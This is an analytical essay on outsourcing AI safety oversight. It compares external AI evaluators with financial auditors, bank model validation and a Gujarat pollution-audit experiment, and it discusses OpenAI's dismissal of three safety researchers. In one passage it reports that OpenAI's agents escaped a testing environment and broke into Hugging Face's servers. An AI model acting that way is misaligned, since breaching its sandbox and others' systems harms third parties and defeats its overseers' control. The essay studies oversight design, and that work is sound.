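# Can AI safety oversight be outsourced without losing independence?

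## What outsourced safety oversight is, and what effective challenge requires

Outsourced safety oversight means having people from outside an AI company check whether its models, and its conduct in building them, are safe. The company usually pays these people, and even when it does not, it decides whether to give them access. Companies have similarly hired and paid their own financial auditors for more than a century. In both fields, the worry is that an examiner who needs the company's goodwill will be too lenient.

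The practice spread quickly in 2026. In October, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests the most capable AI models, had begun to receive access close to an employee's. Anthropic also named the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators. On 16 November, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR; Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming; and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of neural networks. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of assessors but argued that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September.

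### The work and the people who do it

Safety oversight inside an AI company covers roughly four jobs. Staff test models for dangerous abilities and test how strong the safeguards around them are. They review the case for release, the written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. They monitor what customers, employees and the models do once a model is in use. And they audit whether the company followed its own rules, such as whether it ran a required test before launch.

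Outsiders became involved in safety oversight mainly through testing. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines third-party assessments as evaluations of frontier models that confirm, or add evidence to, claims about safety. This definition leaves out most of what happens around the model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for a wider scope because many risks depend on procedures and controls, such as whether the company's monitors cover every deployment, and some arise inside the company long before release. Apollo Research has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to become an embedded evaluator, an assessor who works inside the company with access to its systems and staff. The argument still holds, because nobody can learn from a finished model whether the company ignored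 an alarm during its training.

Outside reviewers have also begun to examine the case for release. METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, assessing the company's written argument about the danger of a model automating AI research. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a wider pilot that looked at misalignment risk (the risk that AI agents act against their developers' intentions) inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models.

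Some outside work is not a check on the company. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body of AI developers, lists three uses for assessors: confirming the developer's own tests, probing a safety claim with their own methods, and supplementing the developer's staff when it lacks expertise or enough people. A biologist who helps write a test during a busy month is supplementing the staff. The biologist may do excellent work but has not been asked to judge whether the company reached the right conclusion.

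The kind of organisation matters too, because it determines who directs the assessor and who reads the findings. A consultancy sells expertise to many clients for profit. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead work that includes attacking models to find weaknesses, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this capacity over five years. Accenture also helps businesses and governments deploy AI, so it knows how customers use the models and presumably has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies that make them.

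A nonprofit evaluator has no shareholders and can raise money from sources other than the AI company it evaluates. In August 2026, for example, METR reported commitments of around $71 million over six months. But a nonprofit evaluator still needs access, which only the AI company can give.

An outsourced internal audit team does work that the company's own auditors would otherwise do. Internal auditors check whether other departments follow the rules, and they normally report to the board rather than to the managers they examine. Their reports stay inside the company.

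Near-shore staff are outsiders only in that they work for a contractor or subsidiary in a nearby, cheaper country. A team at headquarters sets their tasks, such as grading a model's answers or reading conversations that an automated filter has flagged. An analyst who thinks a test is worthless will usually have to say so to the person who designed it.

### Effective challenge

Banks have dealt with a version of this problem for years. They use statistical models to price loans and estimate losses, and the people who build a model are poorly placed to find its faults, so US regulators expect someone else to examine it. The Federal Reserve issued the current guidance, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), on 17 April 2026 with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation.

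Its central idea is effective challenge, which means critical analysis by objective experts who evaluate a model's risk and bring about appropriate changes, from development to monitoring. The regulators require reviewers to have the expertise to criticise the model, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing and influence in the organisation to get changes made.

Standing will often be the hardest of these for outsiders to get. An employee with a senior title can hold up a launch meeting, but a contractor has no place in the hierarchy and may never learn that the meeting took place. METR's review of the Risk Report is only modest evidence that an outsider can have influence, since rewriting a report is a much smaller concession than delaying a model. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report as METR's updated review anticipated, and committed to publishing a further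 review if other changes affected its opinions.

SR 26-2 replaced SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance in which regulators based effective challenge on incentives, competence and influence. The new guidance keeps competence and influence under different names but replaces "incentives" with "independence". The 2011 wording is the better guide for judging a paid assessor, because an outside firm can seem independent just by being outside, while asking about incentives means asking what the reviewer gains or loses by speaking up. An outside firm whose contract comes up for renewal next year may have worse incentives than a tenured employee. SR 26-2 does still mention misaligned incentives, as an example of a conflict of interest between the group that develops a model and the group that validates it.

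The regulators also write that the quality of validation depends on how rigorous and effective the review is, not on how the bank's risk function is structured. On this view, outsourcing a review does not in itself determine its quality. This seems right as far as it goes, but it is a statement of policy, and the regulators cite no study to support it. The law firm Davis Polk notes that the regulators issued the revision partly to reduce unnecessary burden on banks, which gives them a reason to prefer flexible language about structure.

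The Federal Reserve and its partners offer only a few lines on outside help. They say a bank that uses external resources should keep proper oversight of them, include their work in its wider risk management and define who is responsible for what. This advice is sensible for hiring a specialist, but it fits less well when the outsider is supposed to challenge the company's leadership, because "proper oversight" then means that the people under examination supervise the examiner. This is less of a problem for banks than for AI companies, because government examiners provide a further check beyond the bank's own reviewers.

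SR 26-2 is only an analogy here. A footnote excludes generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) and agentic AI (systems that act on their own) as too new and fast-changing. The guidance addresses the risk of financial loss, and it is not enforceable even for banks. Davis Polk contrasts this with the 2011 version, which bank examiners long treated as if it had the force of law, and reports that the regulators have promised a request for information on banks' use of AI. A company or a critic can still apply SR 26-2's test to any assessor.

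### Finding a fault and reporting it

Economists of auditing arrived at a similar idea from another direction. The accounting scholar DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, defined the quality of an audit as the probability, in the market's estimation, that the auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. Written out:

quality = P(discovers the fault) × P(reports it, having discovered it)

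Because the two rates multiply, a high discovery rate cannot make up for a low reporting rate, or the reverse. An assessor who finds 80% of serious faults but reports only half of them discloses 40% of all serious faults. Better tools that raise the discovery rate to 90% would bring that total only to 45%, while raising the reporting rate to 90% instead would bring it to 72%.

Discovery depends mostly on expertise and access, and reporting depends mostly on independence. The formula has no term for standing. This omission matters little in financial auditing, because investors and lenders read the auditor's opinion and can act on it themselves. It matters more when a safety finding goes only to the company's management. If management acts on half of such reports, the 40% becomes 20%.

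DeAngelo's better-known argument concerns why an auditor who has found a problem might keep quiet. *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing* (Simunic and Stein, 1986) describes it. The first audit of a new client costs more than later ones because the auditor has to learn the business. Firms competing for the client know this, so they bid below cost for the first year, a practice called low-balling, and earn the money back through later fees that exceed their costs. These expected profits are called quasi-rents, and the auditor loses them if the client leaves.

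Suppose the first year's work costs a firm $5 million and each later year costs $3 million. The firm bids $3 million for the first year and loses $2 million. It then charges $3.2 million a year for ten years and, ignoring interest, breaks even. After the first year, the firm has already taken the loss, and the $2 million of profit it expects from later years depends on keeping the client.

Now the auditor finds a serious fault. Assume that reporting it will certainly cost the firm the client, that silence will certainly keep the client, and that the firm cares only about money. Silence is worth $2 million. If there is a 10% chance that the fault comes to light later and exposes the auditor, the expected cost of silence is 10% of the penalty. Reporting pays only if

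0.10 × penalty > $2 million, so penalty > $20 million.

At a 50% chance of exposure, a penalty above $4 million is enough. A higher chance of exposure therefore lowers the penalty needed, and so does protection against dismissal. If reporting loses the client only half the time, staying silent saves an expected $1 million, and the penalty threshold at a 10% chance of exposure falls to $10 million.

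A $20 million penalty could come from fines and lawsuits or, as DeAngelo argued, from the auditor's other clients, who may leave when the cover-up becomes public. The future profits from those clients, or quasi-rents, act as what she called a "collateral bond" for honest behaviour, and she concluded that large audit firms should be more independent than small ones. If every client is worth $2 million in future profit, a firm with 100 clients puts $198 million at risk by covering up for one of them. An assessor that works only for frontier AI companies might have four clients. It would put $6 million at risk, and honesty would be more profitable only if the chance of exposure were above one in three. By this argument, a large, diversified consultancy has an advantage over a small specialist, though the advantage may disappear once we count other work the consultancy hopes to sell to the same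 AI company.

Parts of the theory are weakly supported. Simunic and Stein objected that nobody had demonstrated a significant learning curve in auditing, and called the link between a firm's size and its chance of *discovering* a breach very vague. They also thought that DeAngelo had largely ignored why a company would want a credible auditor. An AI company that wants governments and customers to believe its safety claims has such a reason, and it may tolerate bad news in order to have an assessor they believe.

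Even a nonprofit assessor that takes no fee can lose its access, and with it much of its ability to do the work its donors support. Access then takes the place of the quasi-rent in the calculation, which is otherwise much the same, except that nobody can put a figure on the value of access.

### Independence in fact and in appearance

Auditors distinguish independence in fact from independence in appearance. An assessor is independent in fact if no bias affects their judgement, and independent in appearance if an outsider who knew about the relationships and money involved would see no reason to suspect bias. An assessor can have either kind of independence without the other. A scrupulous person on the company's payroll may be independent in fact but look compromised, while a person with no financial tie may defer to old friends on the development team.

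Outsiders can observe only the appearance of independence, so the rules cover things they can check. Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. This standard can be hard to meet. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reported that Anthropic will pay Accenture itself, although it says pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture could probably do without the fee easily, in which case the fee does not make it dependent on Anthropic. Outsiders would still want to know how much Faculty, the unit doing the work, relies on the contract.

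At the top of its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) disclosed that it had worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the text. METR may have written exactly what it believed, but readers cannot tell because they do not know what it would have published without the approval step.

The appearance of independence matters beyond public relations. Anthropic says it admits evaluators because it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, since some of it could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. The public therefore has to take the assessor's word for what the unpublished evidence shows. If people have good reason to doubt that word, the arrangement fails in its public purpose even when the assessor is honest. DeAngelo's definition also depends on appearance,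 since it uses the probability that the market assigns.

### How researchers measure audit quality

Nobody observes either of DeAngelo's probabilities directly. An auditor signs a clean opinion after missing a fraud, after finding one and keeping quiet, or when the client had nothing to hide. Most of the evidence on what makes paid examiners honest therefore relies on indirect measures of audit quality. DeFond and Zhang (2014), in *A review of archival auditing research*, complained that researchers use many such measures with little guidance on how to choose among them. They saw a deeper problem in that audit quality is hard to separate from the quality of the client's own accounts. Three measures are very common.

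Accruals are the part of reported profit that has not arrived or left as cash, such as a sale the customer hasn't paid for. To estimate discretionary accruals, researchers statistically predict how large a company's accruals should be and attribute the rest to managers' discretion. A large remainder suggests that managers stretched the figures and the auditor let them, but it can equally mean that the company is unusual or the prediction is poor.

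A going-concern opinion is an auditor's warning that the client may not survive the coming year. Clients hate these warnings, so many researchers treat a willingness to issue them as a sign of independence. But an auditor can also issue too many. *There's No Place Like Home* studied US auditors outside the four largest firms and found that those in states with high rates of first-time warnings were up to 6% more likely to issue one themselves. The extra warnings led to more false alarms without reducing the number of clients that failed without a warning.

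A restatement is a correction that a company makes to accounts it has already published. It is fairly direct evidence that the audit let an error through. However, somebody has to find the error first, so if a cover-up succeeds, the audit counts as good by this measure.

Two studies have checked these measures against better information about what auditors did. For *The Validity of Publicly Available Measures of Audit Quality*, Aobdia obtained confidential records from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects US audit firms. The board's inspectors, all former auditors, typically spend about a week on an audit and record a deficiency when the team did too little work to support its opinion. They found deficiencies in 27% of 3,997 company-years between 2003 and 2012. A restatement raised that probability by 11%, while a one-standard-deviation increase in the absolute value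 of discretionary accruals raised it by only 2%. Going-concern opinions were associated with *worse* audits. Aobdia suggests that the warning works as a disclaimer, so auditors who issue one fear lawsuits less and do less work. Together, the public measures explained between 6% and 15% of the variation in deficiencies.

In *Measuring Audit Quality*, Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng (2021) assessed audits using accusations against auditors instead of inspections. They read 141 enforcement releases from the US Securities and Exchange Commission and 153 class action lawsuits that courts had not dismissed, and identified the six most common complaints against auditors, including insufficient evidence and lack of independence. Restatements predicted all six complaints, while discretionary accruals predicted none. The parties settled most of these cases, so the complaints remain allegations. A restatement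 may also prompt a regulator or lawyer to investigate, which would make part of the link circular. The comparison group offers some protection against this, because it consisted of companies whose managers had faced similar cases but whose auditors had not.

Studies that credit a rule with better audits have usually found a change in one of these proxies for audit quality. A fall in restatements is stronger evidence of better audits than a fall in discretionary accruals. A rise in going-concern opinions is weak evidence unless the researchers also counted false alarms, meaning warnings about companies that then survived.

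Auditors can look good or bad depending on whether they are judged by inspections or by outcomes. Doxey, Mathews and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Audit Quality*, judged US auditors by whether their opinions turned out to be accurate and rated that accuracy as extraordinarily high. The head of the inspection board had called a 46% rate of deficient audits unacceptable. Both can be right, because most companies' accounts contain no serious error, so even a careless auditor who approves them will usually be correct. Similarly, an assessor who approves an AI model after barely testing it will be correct if the model does no harm.

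## Deciding which oversight work to contract out

An AI company that brings in outsiders still has to decide how much of the oversight work to give them. Other companies have faced this choice for decades with internal audit, where they can employ their own auditors, hire a firm to do the whole job, or combine the two. Some AI companies now also have a regulatory reason to consider it. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, signatories should make someone responsible for assuring the board that the company manages systemic risk adequately. They can choose an employee or an outsider.

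Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) compared the options in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, written for a taskforce at Arcadia Impact, a London organisation. They relied on auditing standards and earlier writing on AI governance, and did not test any of the arrangements.

### Three ways to source internal audit

An in-house team works under a chief audit executive, who plans the audits and reports to the board. Its independence comes from that reporting line, from separation from the product and safety teams, and from pay that does not depend on launching models. Its members stay long enough to learn how procedures work in practice and to check whether managers fixed the last set of problems. They can examine very sensitive material without taking it outside the company's secure systems.

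Finding the right people is harder. AI companies have plenty of technical experts but may have nobody who knows how to run an audit, and safety researchers who move into audit may end up checking controls they recently designed. Gomez and colleagues want a cooling-off period for such moves. They also expect outsiders to give less weight to a purely internal team, because the company is in effect assessing itself.

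With full outsourcing, a provider supplies nearly all the auditors and the company keeps only a liaison. The provider can start quickly, has run many audits and knows how other companies handle similar problems. It also looks independent. But it knows little about the company's technology or habits, so it may struggle to tell whether a control works or is only documented. The company must also either share sensitive information with the provider or restrict the audit so much that it has little value. Monzo, a British bank, began with fully outsourced internal audit, moved to a mixed arrangement and had brought most of the work in-house by 2024. This example shows that a company can change its arrangement as it grows, but it doesn't show whether the audits improved.

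Co-sourcing keeps an in-house head of audit, who owns the plan and the reporting line to the board, and brings in outside specialists for particular audits. Gomez and colleagues rate it as low-risk for independence, expertise and cost. For information security, they rate in-house audit as low-risk, co-sourcing as medium-risk and full outsourcing as high-risk.

These ratings are judgements, and the one for outsourcing's risk to independence looks too low. Gomez and colleagues rate it "low" because an outside firm looks independent, but they also warn that the same firm may sell consulting or software to the company. A provider that supplies the whole audit department also has a large contract to lose, which is the problem DeAngelo described.

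The main argument for an internal chief audit executive is flexibility. Suppose an audit requires knowing how the company protects its model weights, the files that would let a thief run the model. The executive can inspect the most sensitive evidence personally and give an outside specialist confirmed answers about it. The specialist can see less sensitive material directly, perhaps in a clean room (a secured workspace that data cannot leave) or for a limited time. When new models raise new dangers, the executive can hire different specialists without rebuilding the department. A senior employee with a mandate from the board also has the standing that effective challenge requires and that contractors usually lack.

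An assessor who relies mainly on a company's answers can find flaws in its argument but will rarely discover that an answer is false. Gomez and colleagues cite METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk, in which METR relied mainly on Anthropic's responses to detailed assumptions instead of inspecting the underlying evidence.

Sending every outside finding through the chief audit executive also lets management block a finding by winning over one employee. Outside specialists should therefore be able to report directly to the board, particularly when they disagree with the executive about how serious a problem is.

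Companies can reduce the security risk by having assessors examine data on site. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) provides for a secure on-site environment for its four assessors, including Transluce. Assessors in such an environment still need permission to look at each system, but the company can show them confidential material without sending it off-site, rather than only answering a questionnaire.

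The best arrangement also depends on what needs auditing. Gomez and colleagues distinguish between audits of the model, of the systems around it and of the company's decision-making. Audits of a model's abilities require scarce specialists, can delay a release and go out of date quickly as people find new ways around the safeguards. Audits of access controls, logs and incident response can use established IT auditing methods, so a general consultancy may do them well. Audits of decision-making are the cheapest, because auditors mostly read documents and interview people.

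However, a cheap audit that only reviews paperwork can mislead. The credit bureau Equifax had risk registers and written incident procedures before its 2017 data breach, but it left known vulnerabilities unpatched, and attackers exploited them. An auditor who had only read the procedures might well have approved them. A company therefore gets little outside challenge where it matters if it contracts out the paperwork review but does the technical checks itself.

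### Evidence from company internal audit

In 2004, the accounting researchers Ahlawat and Lowe tested whether internal auditors from outside firms are less partisan than those employed in-house. They gave practising auditors of both kinds a case about one company acquiring another, and assigned some to the buyer's side and others to the seller's. The auditors had to judge how much of the inventory was obsolete. A high estimate benefits the buyer by pushing the price down, and a low one benefits the seller.

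Both in-house and outside auditors gave estimates that favored the company they were working for, whereas an objective auditor would give much the same estimate on either side. The in-house auditors favored their company more, so outsourcing seems to have reduced the bias without removing it.

A later conference paper, *Have Recent Reforms Improved Auditor Objectivity When Providing Non-Audit Services?*, used the same kind of case with 70 external auditors and 69 internal auditors. The external auditors judged the inventory objectively whichever side their client was on. The internal auditors favoured their own company, so *The impact of audit reforms on objectivity* warns that external auditors may rely too much on internal auditors' work. The two groups took part in separate experiments. External auditors also face inspectors and lawsuits, so their objectivity may owe more to regulation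 than to being outsiders. Most AI assessors face no inspectors and little liability.

These experiments also test a particular kind of loyalty, in which the auditor favours the company against another company. A safety assessor has to challenge managers inside the company, and someone who is partisan in a negotiation could still be strict with colleagues. I therefore treat the results as modest evidence in favour of outsiders, and as better evidence that paying an outsider does not make them neutral.

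The evidence from real companies concerns a US rule on outsourcing internal audit. Before 2002, a company could hire the firm that audited its published accounts to do its internal audit as well. After a series of major accounting frauds, Congress banned this in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, though a company may still outsource internal audit to a different firm. The ban is one of several limits on the other services an audit firm may sell to its audit clients.

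Two theories make opposite predictions about banning a company's external auditor from also doing its internal audit. Under economic bonding, the ban should improve the accounts, because an audit firm that earns more from a client becomes less willing to oppose it. Under knowledge spillover, the ban should make the external audit worse, because the firm learns where the client's problems are by doing the internal audit.

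In *Internal Audit Outsourcing and the Risk of Misleading or Fraudulent Financial Reporting*, Prawitt, Sharp and Wood (2012) tested these predictions with proprietary data from before the ban. They compared companies that had outsourced internal audit work to their external auditor with companies that had kept it in-house or given it to another firm. They measured accounting risk, the risk that a company's financial statements contain misleading or fraudulent numbers.

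Companies that used their external auditor for internal audits had lower accounting risk than both comparison groups. Prawitt and colleagues concluded that the ban on this practice had not improved financial reporting, though they accepted that Congress may have had other aims. The result favours letting the same firm do both the internal and external audits. It does not support outsourcing in general, since companies that hired a different firm for internal audits did not share the advantage.

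Selection could explain at least part of this, because companies chose their own arrangements. Reed reports that models of firms' characteristics in Widener and Selto (1999) explained 50% of the variation in internal audit outsourcing, so the companies that outsourced were clearly not a random group. For example, an audit firm might have refused to do internal audits for a client whose accounts already worried it. Low risk would then have led to the outsourcing instead of resulting from it. Companies with simple businesses might also have found the work easier to hand over.

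Selection could also have biased the estimate in the other direction. Abbott, Parker and colleagues (2005), in *Corporate Governance, Audit Quality and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act*, combined a survey of 219 chief internal auditors with company filings from 2001. Companies with effective audit committees (the directors who oversee auditing) were less likely to outsource internal audit to the external auditor. The link was stronger where the committee had authority over dismissing the chief internal auditor. If good committees also help prevent misleading accounts, the companies that used their external auditor for internal audit started at a disadvantage, and the true benefit could be larger than Prawitt and colleagues estimated.

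These studies don't show which kind of selection was stronger. They give fair reason to doubt that combining the two audits damaged the accounts, but only weak reason to believe that it improved them.

Abbott and colleagues also found that effective committees were reluctant to use the external auditor for the regular audit programme, but not for one-off work such as special projects and computing advice. This looks a lot like co-sourcing, in which the company keeps the programme and buys specialist help when it needs it.

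Whether the arrangement looks independent is a separate question, which Lowe and co-authors (1999) studied with lenders before the ban. The Journal of Accountancy reported that lenders had the most confidence in the auditor's independence, and approved the most loans, when the audit firm used different people for the internal and external work. Separate teams would also make an AI assessor look more independent, but they weaken the knowledge spillover because what the inside team learns no longer reaches the outside team automatically.

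An AI company could get some of the benefit without giving one firm both jobs. It could hire one organisation to help with internal audit and another to review the case for release, and require the internal auditors to share their working papers with the reviewer. The reviewer would then know where earlier problems had appeared without having to defend its own earlier work.

### How independent are employees?

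Like paid outsiders, employees who do oversight have a financial stake in pleasing the company. They depend on one company for their whole salary, and often for shares and future promotion too. Many companies also use internal audit as a training ground for future managers, so an internal auditor may be examining the work of a future boss.

Hoos, Messier and colleagues (2018), in *An Experimental Investigation*, tested how internal auditors' judgement is affected by whom they report to and by whether their department serves as a training ground. In training-ground departments, auditors who reported to senior management rather than the audit committee made risk assessments that matched what managers wanted. Auditors in these departments also recommended management's preferred investment more favourably.

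Reporting to the board should help, but the auditors unexpectedly made more favourable recommendations to the audit committee than to management. Perhaps they were reluctant to embarrass managers in front of the board. An AI company that adopts the chief audit executive model therefore cannot assume that auditors will be franker if they report directly to the board. It should also stop treating audit as a step towards a job in the teams that build models.

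Three safety researchers at OpenAI found in the autumn of 2026 that employment offers less protection than it may seem to. That July, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine internal records of the attack, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

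On 1 October, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and that Korbak had been METR's technical point of contact. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

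Korbak said OpenAI told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR. He said it told him this verbally, without giving details or putting anything in writing. He replied that talking to METR had been his job. Balesni said OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied.

By Wang's account, OpenAI said it dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that she had permission to use the inbox for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove her access once she no longer needed it. They write that when she opened a sensitive email by accident, she reported it to the executive within minutes.

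OpenAI said instead that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It told NPR that each of the three had broken policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). In an internal memo, a research leader wrote that OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising concerns. OpenAI has not published the specific violations, and METR declined to comment.

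The public evidence cannot settle why OpenAI dismissed the three. Both sides have a reputation to protect, and only OpenAI has the investigation's findings. The two accounts may also contradict each other less than they seem to. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI was still developing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation during the work. An employee could have acted in good faith and still done something that managers considered obviously unacceptable.

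The case shows that being an employee does not guarantee that someone can challenge the company safely. If Korbak's account of the meeting is right, someone doing sensitive oversight work can lose their job in a day without a written reason. Even if OpenAI's account is correct, colleagues who do not know the details may become more careful about talking to assessors. This matters especially for co-sourcing, because outside specialists depend on employees like Korbak to explain systems and find records.

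Three dismissals at one company do not show that outsiders are safer. They give no rate to compare with how often companies drop outside assessors, and none of the people dismissed was an internal auditor with a formal reporting line to the board. The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR or to narrow outsiders' access. OpenAI did not end that work, and it included METR in its November agreements. The access is narrower than Altman promised, as NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reported, but no public evidence links the restrictions to the dismissals.

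### Dividing the work

Employees and outsiders are vulnerable in different ways, so a company should avoid relying entirely on either. Outsiders are most useful where another person can check the result, such as when they demonstrate an attack that gets past a safeguard. Work that needs long familiarity with the company, or constant access to its most sensitive systems, is better shared between employees and outsiders.

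The company should decide whether to accept the remaining risk and approve a release, and should answer for those decisions, however good the assessor is. If the assessor decides, managers can blame it when something goes wrong, and it has a reason to defend its decision at the next review. The assessor can still have the right to raise an objection with the board before the company decides.

A company also needs employees who understand the work well enough to tell a thorough assessment from a superficial one. Without them, managers cannot write a sensible brief or recognise when an assessor has tested the wrong thing. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* reports that OpenAI broke up its preparedness team in August 2026, having earlier dissolved its superalignment and AGI readiness teams. The specialists may still work elsewhere in a company after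 such a change, but someone needs to be explicitly assigned to read assessors' reports critically and follow up on them.

| Type of work | Who should do it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a model for dangerous abilities | Contract out, alongside the company's own tests | Specialists are scarce, and a separate team can expose weak tests |
| Attacking safeguards | Contract out | Outsiders have no attachment to the design, and the company can reproduce a successful attack |
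| Reviewing the written case for release | Contract out | The people who wrote an argument are poorly placed to find its gaps |
| Auditing whether the company followed its own rules | Co-source | Employees know where the records are, while outsiders make it harder to bury a finding |
| Checking access controls, logs and incident response | Co-source | Established IT audit methods apply, but the work exposes sensitive systems |
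| Investigating a serious incident | Co-source | The company must act at once and holds the evidence, but should not be the only judge of its own conduct |
| Monitoring models and users day to day | Co-source | Contractors can review large volumes of alerts, but an employee must have the authority to intervene quickly |
| Setting the audit plan and following up findings | Keep in-house, under a chief audit executive who reports to the board | Someone with standing must see the whole programme and press managers to fix problems |
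| Accepting the remaining risk | Keep with senior management and the board | The people who accept a risk should answer for its consequences |
| Deciding on release | Keep with senior management and the board | An assessor who approves a release would later have to judge its own decision |
| Keeping staff able to judge the assessor's work | Keep in-house | A company that cannot recognise a poor assessment cannot correct or replace the assessor |

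## Deciding who chooses and pays the assessor

In most industries, the company under examination chooses its assessor, pays it and decides whether to keep it. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, wrote that in every auditing market they knew of, the audited party hires its auditor directly. They tested an alternative in the Indian state of Gujarat. Their experiment is the best evidence on who should choose and pay the assessor, because they assigned factories at random to the existing system or the new one and could compare the auditors' reports with independent measurements.

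### The old audit system in Gujarat

In 1996, Gujarat's High Court ordered highly polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory in the study hired and paid a private audit firm. The firm's staff visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the factory's wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the factory and the state's pollution regulator.

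On paper, the system had several safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. An auditor that filed false figures could lose its certificate. The regulator also used its power over factories, cutting off the utilities of about one in ten of those in the study in the year before the experiment.

Even so, factories, auditors and the regulator all considered the audits unreliable. Interviewees said that a factory could buy a report for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, or about $200 to $300. Factories that stayed in the old system reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, would have cost around 40,000. Some auditors were evidently skipping measurements, which are an unnecessary expense if the auditor and the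 factory have already agreed on the result.

### What the reforms changed

Working with the regulator, Duflo and colleagues took all 473 eligible factories in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly moved about half of them to a new system for two years. The new system differed in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
- The auditor's fee came from a central pool, which the researchers had raised for the study. It was a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
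- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements, typically about ten days later. These back-checks were unannounced, though the auditors knew they might happen.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose figures came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

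Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked factories in the old system, where auditors had no warning that this might happen. The auditors had reported that 93% of these factories were within the legal limit for particulate matter, the dust and soot from their boilers. They had placed 73% between three-quarters of the limit and the limit. The colleges found only 19% in that range and 59% over the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal.

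The new system cut these false reports by about 80%, but auditors still put 39% of the particulate readings in the band just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks. Audit firms that worked in both systems at once were 18 percentage points less likely to report a legal reading in the new one, so the arrival of more honest firms cannot explain the improvement. This is encouraging for AI oversight because it implies that the same assessor can behave quite differently under different terms.

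Factories in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their pollution readings were on average 0.21 standard deviations lower than those of factories in the old system, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. Part of this gap comes from a few extremely dirty factories in the old system. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings roughly halves the gap, though Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

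The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the worst polluters, who had the most to fear from an accurate report, were the ones that cleaned up. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases when a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but in less than 10% when it was under one and a half times the limit. An honest AI assessment may likewise change very little if it has no consequences for the company.

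### Why the experiment cannot isolate who pays

Every factory in the new system got an assigned auditor, payment from a central pool and the possibility of back-checks together, so the experiment does not show whether central payment alone makes auditors honest. The researchers had too few factories to test each change separately.

Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes depended on one another. If a pool pays a fixed fee but the factory still picks the auditor, the factory can shop for a lenient one. If the auditor is assigned but the fee is unregulated, the fee may not cover the cost of the measurements. And a better-paid auditor whom nobody checks can pocket the extra money.

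The data provide some evidence on individual parts of the reform. Under the new system, reported pollution fell gradually during the first year, then rose by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second, just as accuracy pay began. Under the old system, auditors reported more accurately if one of their factories had recently had a back-check, even though factories still chose and paid them. This evidence is weaker than the main result because the researchers did not randomise either comparison, but it suggests that checking an assessor's work could help even when a company insists on choosing the assessor.

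DeAngelo's reasoning suggests that the power to choose and dismiss the assessor matters more than the source of the money. In the earlier example, staying silent was worth $2 million to the assessor because reporting the fault would lose the client. That remains true if a pool pays the fee but the company can still dismiss the assessor. If the company pays but somebody else appoints the assessor for a fixed period, the assessor gains nothing by staying silent, because the company can't take the contract away.

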